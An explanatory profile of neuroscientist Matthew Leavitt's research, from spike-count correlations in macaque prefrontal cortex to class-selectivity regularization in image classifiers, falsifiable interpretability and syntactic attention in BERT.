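# Matthew L. Leavitt: from primate neuroscience to Facebook AI Research, MosaicML and DatologyAI

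## Who is Matthew Leavitt, and what did he learn from recording the primate prefrontal cortex?

Matthew L. Leavitt is a neuroscientist who now studies the data used to train AI systems. He took his PhD in neuroscience at McGill University in Montreal, where by 2013 he was publishing on the brains of macaque monkeys. He then turned to artificial neural networks during a residency at Facebook AI Research, where he worked with Ari Morcos, another neuroscientist who had changed fields. From Facebook he went to MosaicML, which worked on making neural networks cheaper to train, and became its head of data research. Databricks, a data management firm, agreed to buy MosaicML in June 2023 for roughly $1.3 billion, according to the Kempner Institute's *Generative AI Platform Developed by Kempner's Jonathan Frankle Acquired by Databricks* (2023). Morcos founded DatologyAI with Bogdan Gaza and Leavitt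 in September 2023, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer, and DatologyAI lists Leavitt as a co-founder. The computer science index entry *Matthew L. Leavitt* lists at least 17 of his papers in that field, dated from 2020 to March 2026.

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training means repeatedly adjusting those weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Units are loose counterparts of neurons, the cells of the brain, and researchers ask much the same question about what makes each respond. The selectivity of a neuron or unit is how much more strongly it responds to some stimuli than to others. A neuron that fires twenty times a second when a light appears on the left, and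 twice a second when it appears on the right, is highly selective for position. A representation is distributed when the information lies in the joint activity of many neurons or units, so that someone reading only one would miss most of it.

At McGill, Leavitt worked with the neurophysiologist Julio Martinez-Trujillo on the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. It matters for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds after it has left the senses. Experiments in the 1970s had shown that prefrontal neurons in monkeys keep firing while the animal remembers something that is no longer in view. Most later recordings used single electrodes, which pick up one neuron or a handful at a time. Such recordings can show what a neuron responds to most strongly, but learning how neurons at some distance from each other act together requires recording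 many of them at the same moment.

### Neurons that vary together

The McGill group did this with microelectrode arrays, small square grids of needles that a surgeon pushes about a millimetre into the cortex. Each array had ten rows of ten electrodes, 0.4 mm apart, and covered a patch of 4 mm by 4 mm. The quantity of interest was the spike count correlation. A neuron's response is never quite the same twice: under identical conditions it may fire four spikes on one trial and seven on the next. The spike count correlation measures how far two neurons share these ups and downs. If x and y are the two neurons' spike counts over repeated trials of the same condition, it is the ordinary Pearson coefficient,

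r = cov(x, y) / (σx σy),

where cov is the covariance of the counts and σ the standard deviation of each. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall in lockstep, 0 that they vary independently, and −1 that one rises exactly as the other falls.

Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues (2013), in *Structure of Spike Count Correlations Reveals Functional Interactions between Neurons*, measured this in two macaques in area 8a, a region towards the back of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A monkey fixed its gaze on a dot and pressed a lever. After 650 milliseconds a striped patch appeared at one of 40 positions, and later the monkey earned juice by looking towards it. The analysis covered only the 500 milliseconds before the patch appeared, when the monkey was waiting and had nothing to remember yet. The researchers chose this window because two neurons that respond to the same stimulus tend to fire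 together whether or not they influence each other, and a blank screen with a steady gaze removes that explanation.

They recorded 163 neurons and dropped 39 that fired less than once every ten seconds. Of the remaining 124, 90 came from one animal. They also excluded pairs recorded on the same electrode, where errors in telling two neurons' spikes apart can inflate the correlation, which left 1,952 pairs. For a chance baseline, they simulated an independent random neuron with the same firing rate as each real one.

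The mean correlation was small, at 0.031, but clearly above the simulated baseline of zero. In one example pair, with a correlation of 0.08 over 1,024 trials, each neuron's count accounts for less than one percent of the variance in the other's. The mean combines positive and negative correlations. Leavitt and colleagues found significant positive correlations in 25.0 percent of pairs, against 2.9 percent by chance, and significant negative ones in 6.6 percent, against 2.0 percent. They could detect such small correlations partly because their sessions averaged 1,010 trials each. One earlier experiment in the same region had used about ten, which is too few to detect a correlation of this size.

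The correlations between neurons depended on the distance between them and on their tuning, meaning each neuron's profile of responses across positions. Positive correlations became rarer as the distance grew. Among pairs in which both neurons were tuned, the mean correlation was 0.062 when their preferred positions lay within 90 degrees of each other around the fixation dot, and 0.012 when those positions were more than 90 degrees apart. Among tuned pairs with dissimilar preferences, negative correlations became more common as the distance between the neurons grew. Neurons in this area sit in columns about 0.7 mm wide, whose members share a preference. Leavitt and colleagues interpreted the results to mean that neighbouring columns mostly excite one another and that distant columns with opposed preferences inhibit one another, which might help the brain choose between competing targets.

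The evidence for excitation between similar neurons is stronger than the evidence for inhibition between dissimilar ones. Only the dissimilar pairs had more negative correlations than expected by chance, but the similar pairs narrowly missed the same threshold (p = 0.058), and a direct comparison of the two groups showed no significant difference (p = 0.487). The case for long-range inhibition therefore rests mainly on the trend with distance. Distance and tuning together also explained less than a tenth of the variation in correlation between pairs. Moreover, correlated activity does not prove that two neurons are connected. Leavitt and colleagues acknowledged that input from elsewhere in the brain, reflecting attention or preparation, could produce the same result, though they thought this less likely because such input would have to vary with distance and preference in the same way.

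Five years later another group, Safavi, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2018), found a different spatial pattern using arrays of the same size lower down, in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. *Nonmonotonic spatial structure of interneuronal correlations in prefrontal microcircuits* reports that while awake monkeys watched drifting stripes, the mean correlation fell from 0.0167 between neurons 1 mm apart to 0.0098 at 2.5 mm, then rose to 0.0207 at 4 mm. Distant neurons were as strongly correlated as near ones, mostly because of pairs that responded to the same things.

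The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different regions and conditions. In the awake animals, Safavi and colleagues saw the dip and recovery only during visual stimulation, and between trials the correlations hardly changed with distance. Still, a steady decline with distance can't be treated as a general rule of prefrontal wiring. Correlations also depend on the kind of neuron. In *Correlated variability in primate superior colliculus depends on functional class* (2023), Katz, Yu and colleagues recorded from a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and found that correlations differed between functional classes of neuron. They were highest in a class that was especially correlated when the animal had to move its eyes from memory. An average for a whole region, such as 0.031, may therefore not match the correlation in any particular population within it.

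### Useful neurons that carry no memory

The 2013 experiment showed that prefrontal neurons vary together, but it did not test whether this affects what they encode. Leavitt and his co-authors examined that question in *Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles* (2017), using a task that, unlike the earlier one, required the monkeys to remember a position. During the memory period, much as in the earlier experiment, coupling was stronger between similarly tuned neurons, and there were signs of increased inhibition between dissimilarly tuned ones.

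They then used a linear decoder, a simple statistical method that weights each neuron's activity and adds up the results. The total is used to estimate which position the animal is remembering, and the decoder's accuracy measures how much usable information the group of neurons carries. The correlations sometimes improved decoding and sometimes worsened it, depending on how many neurons were in the group and how they were tuned. They next searched for the best small groups and found that relatively few neurons were enough for nearly the best performance the decoder could reach. The neurons in these groups were more scattered across the cortex, and varied more in how far their preferences agreed, than expected from the full recorded population. The groups often included neurons that were poor at distinguishing the remembered positions but still improved decoding through their correlations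 with the rest.

A neuron that carries no information about a memory by itself can still help someone read that memory. The following example, with two neurons and made-up numbers, shows how.

Suppose neuron A fires on average 2 more spikes when the monkey remembers "left" than when it remembers "right", and that its count fluctuates from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 2. The separation between the two memories, the difference in means divided by the noise, is 2 / 2 = 1.0. Neuron B fires the same average number of spikes for both memories, so on its own it is worthless. But it has the same amount of noise as A, and its noise has a correlation of 0.8 with A's. When B fires more than usual, A is probably firing more than usual as well, for reasons unrelated to the memory. A decoder can correct for this by taking A's count and subtracting 0.8 times B's:

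- The difference between the memories stays at 2 spikes, because B contributes the same amount to both.
- The variance of the noise becomes 4 + 0.64 × 4 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.44, so its standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.2.
- The separation rises to 2 / 1.2 = 1.67.

Neuron B is like a second microphone that picks up only the hum of the room, so an engineer can subtract that hum from the recording of the speaker.

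The same arithmetic shows how correlations can do harm. Suppose B has the same preference as A and also fires 2 more spikes for "left". If the noise in the two neurons were independent, adding their counts would give a separation of 1.41. With a noise correlation of 0.8, the separation is only 1.05, hardly better than A alone, because the two neurons make mostly the same errors. The result is just as poor for two neurons with opposite preferences and negatively correlated noise. For isolated pairs, then, the pattern that Leavitt found in the prefrontal cortex (positive correlation between like neurons, negative between unlike ones) is unhelpful. This may partly explain why the best groups in 2017 had such mixed preferences and included some poorly selective neurons.

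A correlation of 0.8 is also far larger than the correlations typical of the recordings. One helper neuron improves the separation by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). The gain is about 20 percent at a correlation of 0.55, the top of the scale on which Leavitt and colleagues plotted their 2013 pairs, and less than a tenth of one percent at the average of 0.031. Any benefit in a real brain has to come from unusually well-matched pairs or build up over many neurons, so answering the question required a decoder that works on whole groups.

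The publicity for the 2017 study went further than its results. In the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Nerve cells in our brains work together in harmony* (2017), Martinez-Trujillo explained that neurons the field had thought "useless" have a purpose when they work with others, which is a fair summary. The same release described the research as turning decades of work on its head, which is harder to accept because neuroscientists had been analysing how correlations affect the information in groups of neurons for years. Leavitt's own 2013 paper cites a 2006 review of the subject. The 2017 study added evidence from prefrontal neurons during a memory task. Its decoding method shows that information is available to an outside reader who has learned the right weights, but not whether other parts of the monkey's brain read these neurons in the same way.

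Chiang, Wallis and Rich later reported a similar result in *Cognitive strategies shift information from single neurons to populations in prefrontal cortex*. When monkeys used a strategy in a memory task, individual prefrontal neurons became less tuned, while decoding from the population stayed as good or got better. An experimenter who looked only at single neurons would have concluded that the memory had weakened.

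### Does the firing last?

Leavitt's 2017 study started from the standard account of working memory, in which neurons hold a memory by firing throughout the delay. It tested the hypothesis that this sustained firing comes from recurrent dynamics, in which connected neurons keep one another active after the stimulus has gone. The correlations were consistent with this hypothesis, but researchers have since disputed the sustained firing itself.

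If a neuron fires in short bursts at different moments on different trials, its average over a hundred trials looks like steady firing. To see what happens on a single trial, an experimenter has to record enough neurons at once to read the memory from moment to moment. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded from three monkeys this way with Neuropixels probes, silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites. Over 25 sessions they collected signals from 8,225 sources, some of them single neurons and some small clusters that the software could not separate. On each trial, a spot flashed for 50 milliseconds at one of eight positions, and the monkey had to remember the position for about a second and a half.

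At each moment of the delay, a decoder estimated the probability of the correct position relative to the opposite one. On single trials, this confidence dropped to chance and recovered, often several times within one delay. In 19 of the 25 sessions, a model with two levels of confidence described the data better than a model with one. Panichello and colleagues called the two conditions "On" and "Off" states. On states lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and Off states 146. To check that the states were real, they identified them from half of the neurons and then examined the other half. In On states, the remembered position explained 8.2 percent of the variance in those neurons' firing. In Off states, it explained 0.7 percent, and firing rates fell back to their resting level. A decoder trained only on Off periods did no better than chance, which makes it unlikely that the neurons had switched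 to a second code.

The monkeys nevertheless remembered the position very well, so something must have preserved the memory during the gaps. Panichello and colleagues found a candidate in the fine timing of spikes between pairs of neurons, which differed with the remembered position even during Off states. They think this means that temporary changes in the strength of connections store the memory while the firing lapses, and help to bring it back.

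If a whole population switches between On and Off together, the firing of neurons that prefer the remembered position will rise and fall as a group, and neurons that prefer the opposite position may do the reverse. That alone would produce positive correlations between similar neurons and negative ones between dissimilar neurons, much as Leavitt's 2017 study reported. The pattern therefore fits both explanations, that neurons sustain one another's firing and that they share interruptions. This ambiguity affects the finding about poorly selective neurons less, because a decoder can subtract shared noise whatever its source.

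The standard account still has support. Mozumder and Constantinidis, in *Single-neuron and population measures of neuronal activity in working memory tasks*, compared the two kinds of measure in two monkeys and observed persistent activity in both the prefrontal and the parietal cortex. Panichello and colleagues do not deny that spiking matters. They found that whether a monkey was in an On or an Off state when the delay ended predicted how well and how fast it responded.

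Leavitt kept some connection with this research after leaving the laboratory. In 2022, when he was at MosaicML, he co-authored a preprint on memory in naturalistic settings, which are very different from experiments in which a monkey stares at a dot.

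## What did he do at Facebook AI Research?

Leavitt took part in the Facebook AI Residency, a research training programme. His papers from the time credit the residency, though people sometimes call the post a postdoc. Morcos, who mentored him there, dates it to 2019 to 2020 in a list of former mentees on his website. Before joining Facebook, Morcos earned a doctorate at Harvard, where he studied how the parietal cortex gathers evidence for a decision, and then worked at the AI company DeepMind.

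The bibliography dblp lists four papers from 2020 by Leavitt and Morcos alone. Three report experiments on class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to one category of input, such as pictures of cats, than to others. The fourth is a position paper on falsifiable research. Leavitt also wrote *ConViT* (2021) with five others. It gave vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, a mild built-in bias toward the local patterns that older convolutional networks detect.

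### Why silencing units was not enough

Researchers often try to explain a network by finding units that respond to something a person can name. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues described a unit in a text-prediction network that tracked sentiment, and many later studies took the same approach. But a unit can respond reliably to cats even if the network can recognise cats without it.

The usual test was ablation, silencing a unit in a trained network and measuring how much worse the network performs. The results conflicted. In 2018 Morcos and other colleagues, using ablation among other methods, found either no link or a negative one between the selectivity of a network's units and its accuracy on new images. Another group confirmed this when it silenced units one at a time, but selectivity appeared to help when it silenced many together. A third group found that silencing selective units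 made a network worse at some classes and better at others, so overall accuracy often hardly changed.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that ablation could not settle whether networks need to learn selective units. One problem is redundancy. If five units all detect cats, silencing any one of them does little, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that detecting cats is unimportant. The other problem is that the rest of the network learned its weights while the silenced unit was present. Even if silencing it does a lot of damage, that shows only how much the trained network depends on it, not whether the network could have learned to work without it. To find that out, Leavitt and Morcos had to change what happened during training.

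### One number to turn up or down

They needed a measure of selectivity that the training process could itself act on. They took one that Morcos had used in 2018, modelled on measures from neuroscience:

SI = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max)

Here μmax is the unit's highest mean response to any one class, and μ−max is its mean response to all the other classes. A unit with a mean response of 6 to cats and 2 to everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

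The index changes smoothly as the weights change, so it can go straight into the loss. Leavitt and Morcos added it as a regularizer, a term that pushes a network towards or away from some property:

loss = classification error − α × (mean SI)

The classification error is the standard cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The scale α sets whether training encourages or discourages selectivity, and how strongly. When α is −1, the loss is the error plus the mean selectivity, so training favours less selective units; when α is +1, the mean selectivity is subtracted from the error instead, so training favours more selective ones. When α is 0, the network trains as usual.

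Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index within each layer before averaging across layers, because deeper layers have more units and would otherwise dominate. They left out the final layer, whose units have to be selective because each one stands for a class.

### What happened to accuracy

They trained the convolutional network ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 classes. They trained two others, ResNet20 and a network resembling the older VGG16, on CIFAR10, which has ten classes. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies from different random starting points. The table gives the results of reducing selectivity.

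| Network and images | Mean selectivity at α = 0 | Reduction in selectivity | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 1.6 times | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 3 times | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 0.22 | about 2.5 times | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 0.22 | about 20 times | about −2 |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 0.35 | 5 times | −0.5 |
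| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 0.35 | 10 times | about −1 |

On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 percent at α = −1. It declined at more negative values of α, and beyond −3.5 it fell below that of an ordinary network.

Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, even at the weakest setting tested. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 percent. Leavitt and Morcos described trained networks as "perched precariously at a performance cliff", meaning that they learn about as much selectivity as they can without losing accuracy.

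Leavitt and Morcos tested whether dead units, which no longer respond to any image, could explain that collapse. Strong pressure towards selectivity had left many dead units in ResNet20, and a network with fewer working units should do worse. They repeated the experiment with a modified response function that kept every unit alive, and accuracy still collapsed. They also checked whether selectivity scores were rising because units responded to almost no images. At α = 0.7, most units in ResNet20 still responded to more than 80 percent of images, yet accuracy had already dropped by 5 percent.

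The authors concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to perform well. The evidence that it isn't necessary is good but limited. These networks can perform well with a small fraction of the selectivity they normally learn, but removing nearly all of it hurts performance. The evidence for "harmful", the word in the title, is mixed. Adding selectivity hurt every network, but reducing it below its normal level improved only ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet.

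### Had the selectivity only moved?

A network could satisfy the regularizer by spreading selectivity over a combination of units, where the index doesn't measure it. Suppose unit A has a mean response of 6 to cats and 5 to dogs, and unit B has 5 to cats and 6 to dogs. Each unit has a selectivity index of only 0.09. But A minus B is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so the next layer can recover the category by subtraction.

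Leavitt and Morcos looked for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that compares the activity of two networks while ignoring differences due only to recombining units in this way. If the regularizer had merely moved selectivity into combinations of units, a low-selectivity network should resemble an ordinary network as closely as another low-selectivity one. For each setting, they compared 190 pairs of low-selectivity networks with 400 mixed pairs, each containing one low-selectivity and one ordinary network. The mixed pairs were less similar at every setting except the weakest one in ResNet18, and the gap widened as the regularizer grew stronger.

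That result shows that the networks had changed by more than a reshuffling, but not that they had lost selectivity. A more direct check was to search each layer for the highest selectivity obtainable from a combination of units. This maximum also fell as the regularizer grew stronger, so selectivity had declined in combinations as well as in individual units. The index still did not capture some of the remaining selectivity, since the best combinations were always more selective than individual units, and in the last two convolutional layers the maximum hardly changed.

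When Leavitt and Morcos applied the regularizer to only part of the network, they found a similar difference between early and late layers. Reducing selectivity in the first three layers reproduced much of the benefit in ResNet18 and did little or no harm to ResNet20. Reducing it in the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a percent and made ResNet20 worse. Selectivity seems least necessary far from the output, where the network does not yet have to produce a classification.

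### From monkeys to image classifiers

One reason Leavitt and Morcos gave for doubting single-unit selectivity was that a population of neurons may not need selective neurons to represent something accurately. As evidence, they cited three neuroscience papers, including Leavitt's own 2017 study of macaques, in which poorly selective neurons improved the readout of a memory.

The experiments on networks support that view with a different kind of evidence. In the monkeys, Leavitt could only observe which neurons were selective and calculate what a decoder would gain from the others. He couldn't raise a monkey whose prefrontal cortex never learned selectivity, but with networks, he and Morcos could do the equivalent 20 times for each setting. However, a result in a small image classifier doesn't establish anything about a brain, or vice versa.

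A unit can also score low on the index while being informative about many classes, as Leavitt and Morcos acknowledged. For example, a unit might have a mean response of 6 to five of the ten CIFAR10 classes and 4 to the other five. Its response helps to narrow down the class, but its index is only about 0.10. The regularizer may therefore have encouraged units that sort classes into groups.

As a partial safeguard, they tried another measure called precision. They took the images that excited a unit most and calculated what share belonged to the most common class among them. Precision fell along with the index. But units tied to a single class also score higher on precision, so it has much the same limitation.

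All the networks were convolutional image classifiers trained on standard benchmarks, and the authors warned that other data and tasks might give different results. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021, according to the index entry *Matthew L. Leavitt*.

### Noise and attack

The accuracy figures above are for clean images. A few months after the first paper, Leavitt and Morcos asked how selectivity affects a network's performance on damaged images. They reported their first results at a workshop in July 2020, in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, and extended them that October in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*.

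They distinguished ordinary corruption, which degrades a picture without regard to the network processing it, from adversarial attacks, which are tailored to the network. The attacker uses the network's weights to work out how to change each pixel to increase the error, and the changes can be so slight that a person would hardly notice them.

Reducing selectivity made the networks better at classifying corrupted images but more vulnerable to adversarial attack, while increasing it gave some protection against attack. On corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures, ResNet18 averaged 13.5 percent accuracy with normal training and 17 percent with reduced selectivity (α = −2), improving on all 15 types of corruption. The larger ResNet50 improved on 14 of 15 types, and ResNet20 improved on 14 of 19 in the CIFAR10 version.

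Training networks to be more robust also changed their selectivity. Selectivity fell when Leavitt and Morcos used AugMix, a training method that makes networks more robust to corruption. It rose when they trained networks on adversarially altered pictures, and stronger alterations raised it further.

A toy calculation suggests why spreading information over many units would help with noise but hurt under attack. Suppose a decision depends on the sum of a hundred units. If noise shifts each unit up or down by 1 at random, most of the shifts cancel and the sum typically moves by about 10. An attacker who can shift all hundred by 1 in the same direction moves it by 100.

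The measurements fit this explanation well for attacks. In low-selectivity networks, a small change in the input produced a larger change in the output, and individual units were more consistently easy to disturb across images. In the early layers, attacks also changed activity along more independent directions than corruption did. The evidence for dilution is weaker. Low-selectivity networks resisted corruption even though their units were easier to disturb on average, and the experiments do not fully explain how.

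In practice, the regularizer makes a network better in some ways and worse in others. Even the better network misclassified 83 percent of the corrupted pictures. Changing selectivity also made no difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to mislabel.

### A use for selective units after all

After moving to MosaicML, Leavitt returned to the question of why networks learn selectivity if they can do without so much of it. He worked with Morcos and three researchers from outside Facebook. Their study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), followed a ResNet-50 as it learned ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The earlier experiments had mostly applied a constant pressure throughout training, but this time the researchers varied when the pressure began.

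Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch, one complete pass through the training pictures. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level in the early and intermediate layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective units in the earlier layers of a trained network are left over from this initial rise.

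To see whether the surge mattered, they silenced units at successive points in training, a method called ablation. In two of the three earlier groups of layers, silencing the most selective units did clearly more damage in the first epochs than later. Even then, silencing units in random order did more damage, so the selective units were never the most important ones in those layers.

The stronger evidence comes from the regularizer. The researchers applied it to the early and intermediate layers at α = −20, a very heavy setting:

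- When they applied it from the very start, the network learned markedly worse and never caught up while the pressure lasted.
- When they waited until epoch 5, the network did almost as well as an untouched one.
- Waiting for a single epoch was enough to avoid most of the harm.

Encouraging extra selectivity in the first epochs did not help either.

This narrows the 2020 conclusion without overturning it. Finished networks still appear to need little selectivity in their earlier layers. In the new experiments, starting regularization at epoch 5 instead of at the beginning made little difference at α = −1, the setting that had produced the best result on Tiny ImageNet. But a network may need selective units early in training, even if it no longer depends on them later. The first paper could not show this because its regularizer was nearly always on from the beginning. Some of the damage it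 reported under strong regularization may therefore have come from disrupting the start of training. The settings are not directly comparable, however, because the 2020 regularizer also acted on the late layers, where selectivity matters more.

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Ranadive and colleagues call early selectivity "critical" to successful training, which is a little too strong. When they suppressed selectivity for the first four epochs and then stopped, accuracy recovered by about epoch 20.

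Nobody yet knows what the selective units contribute. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that they provide a crude shortcut. At the start of training, activity in the early layers closely resembles activity in the late ones, so a unit near the input that responds more strongly to one class could pass that signal almost directly to the output. The resemblance fades over the same few epochs as the surge in selectivity. That timing fits the idea, but the researchers did not test whether the shortcut is what helps the network learn.

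## How does he think neural networks should be studied?

Leavitt's fullest account of method is *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a position paper he wrote with Morcos at Facebook. They argued that interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network produces its outputs, relied too heavily on intuition. When a picture or a unit seemed to make sense, too few researchers asked what result would have proved them wrong.

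They used the bell curve to show how intuition can fail. Most values lie close to the average in one dimension, but almost none do in a thousand, because a point's distance from the centre then depends on a thousand separate deviations, which are very unlikely all to be small at once. If the standard deviation in each dimension is 1, nearly every point lies about 32 (the square root of 1,000) from the centre, give or take one or two, so the points form a shell like a soap bubble, with almost nothing in the middle. The activity of a layer with a thousand units also has a thousand dimensions.

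The main obstacle, in their view, was a lack of falsifiable hypotheses, claims that state in advance what result would show them to be wrong. They named four others:

- Pictures give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not they are accurate.
- Researchers often adopt a method without checking that it reflects anything the network relies on.
- Many findings rest on looking at examples instead of measuring, which leaves room for cherry-picking.
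- Researchers who design methods to help people understand networks seldom test them on people.

### Maps that looked right

Their main example was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that mattered most to a network's output. Most methods for making these maps use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the map of a cat picture highlights the ears, a viewer concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears.

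In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested these methods. They erased what a network had learned by replacing its weights with random ones, then made the maps again. Many of the methods produced nearly the same map as before. The maps also often resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained network. People notice edges too, so a map of edges looks like a sensible explanation even when it has nothing to do with the network.

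Other groups had found further problems. Some methods gave different maps for two networks with identical outputs. In one experiment, people who saw saliency maps were no better at predicting how a network would answer questions about an image, and in another the maps helped only a little. Leavitt and Morcos used these findings to argue that the field had adopted the maps before checking them, though they also credited researchers who had since developed more robust methods.

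Their other example was the single unit. A common technique computes the image that most excites a unit, but Ferenc Huszár had pointed out that if a unit responds to random static, that image may be a plain grey square. And when another group silenced the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues described in 2017, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

### Four versions of one hypothesis

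Leavitt and Morcos then took one claim and improved it in steps. It concerns feature-selective units, which respond to a particular feature such as a curve. In slightly simplified form, the four versions are:

- Very weak: feature-selective units are the foundation of how networks function.
- Weak: if feature selectivity is important, we should find feature-selective units.
- Average: if feature selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating feature-selective units should lower accuracy.
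- Strong: if selectivity in single units is necessary, ablating curve-selective units should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. If networks rely more on combinations of units, removing a curve-selective combination should lower accuracy by more than ablating single units does.

No result could count against the very weak version, because "foundation" is undefined. The weak version makes a prediction that could fail, but it gives no baseline for how many such units would arise by chance, and finding them doesn't show that the network uses them. The average version adds a causal claim, an experiment and a measurable outcome. The strong version also specifies on which images performance should drop and by how much, and it includes a rival explanation with its own prediction.

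Removing a combination of units works differently from silencing a single unit. Suppose the sum of units A and B represents curves, and their activities are 3 and 1. Subtracting 2 from each leaves 1 and −1. The sum is now zero, but the difference is still 2, so any information carried by the difference survives.

Leavitt and Morcos write that these two experiments separate necessity from sufficiency. This conflicts with their objection, repeated earlier in the paper, that silencing single units cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient for good performance, or whether the network needed to learn it. A second ablation experiment has the same limitation because it also starts from a trained network. To test sufficiency, a researcher would have to keep the selective activity and remove the rest, or change selectivity during training, as Leavitt and Morcos had done with their regularizer.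 The paired experiments can only compare how much a trained network depends on single units and on combinations.

Even that comparison needs care, because a single unit is a special case of a combination, and a search over all combinations will always find one at least as selective as the best unit. If removing that combination does more damage than removing the unit, the reason may only be that it was more selective. A fair test would match the two for selectivity. Redundancy, which had already confused the earlier ablation studies, also complicates the comparison. The strong hypothesis is falsifiable, but a failed prediction would be hard to interpret.

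### Intervening while a network learns

A later paper by Leavitt and four co-authors, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), avoids much of this problem. They studied BERT, a masked language model. During training, researchers hide 15 percent of the words or word pieces in a text, and the model learns to fill them in from the rest. BERT does this partly with attention heads, components that set how much information each word takes from every other word.

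Earlier researchers had noticed that some attention heads in a trained BERT link grammatically related words. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this pattern Syntactic Attention Structure. It might explain how the model handles grammar, or it might be a by-product of training, as the human chin may be a by-product of evolution. Across 25 trained copies of BERT, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with grammatical ability. Researchers already knew that removing the specialised heads hurts a finished model, but that shows only that the model can't recover from losing them.

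The researchers therefore followed the model through training. They measured the pattern by how often the best head for each grammatical relation picked out the right word. They tested grammatical ability with BLiMP, which uses pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model should rate the correct sentence as more probable, and guessing would score 50 percent.

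Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, the loss dropped steeply. This is a phase transition, an abrupt change in what a network has learned. The attention pattern shot up at the start of the drop and then levelled off, and grammatical accuracy jumped afterwards, while the loss was still falling. To date each change, Chen and colleagues looked for the step t at which a measure f sped up most, the maximum of

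[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. If accuracy rose by 1 point over the previous 5,000 steps and by 8 over the next 5,000, the value would be 7. The jumps were still there when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, although they acknowledge that different training settings might smooth them out.

The order suggests that grammatical ability depends on the pattern, but it doesn't prove it. For that they added a regularizer:

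loss = prediction error + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ suppresses the pattern, and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Attention pattern | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
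| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability never clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical capabilities to develop. That is a little too strong, since the suppressed models still scored well above chance, and they concede that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these capabilities. Promoting the pattern did not clearly improve grammar and made the model worse at predicting words.

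The effects of delaying the pattern depended on timing. Suppressing it for 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly afterwards, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower than in ordinary training. That advantage had gone by 300,000 steps, so the model learned faster but did not end up better. Under continued suppression, the loss began to fall abruptly at around 6,000 steps, apparently because the model was learning to use more distant words instead. Lifting the suppression in the middle of this change produced the worst models. When the researchers lifted it well afterwards, the usual spike in the pattern never came.

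This experiment comes much closer to the 2020 standard than ablation does. The hypothesis could have failed, because suppressing a by-product would have left the grammar scores unchanged. The model could also have learned another solution over the whole of training, which a network cannot do when its units are silenced afterward. Chen and colleagues cite the class selectivity experiments as a precedent for intervening this way. One weakness is that the regularizer discourages strong attention between related words whatever purpose that attention serves, so it may have disrupted something closely tied to the pattern. Chen and colleagues reply that when they shifted the onset of the pattern, the jump in grammar scores still came after it.

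### How the argument has fared

By 2025, some definitions of the field included falsifiability. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi made it one of four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for causal mechanisms inside networks. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), defines a falsifiable explanation as one that yields testable predictions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, has a checklist for authors that includes whether a paper's claims are falsifiable.

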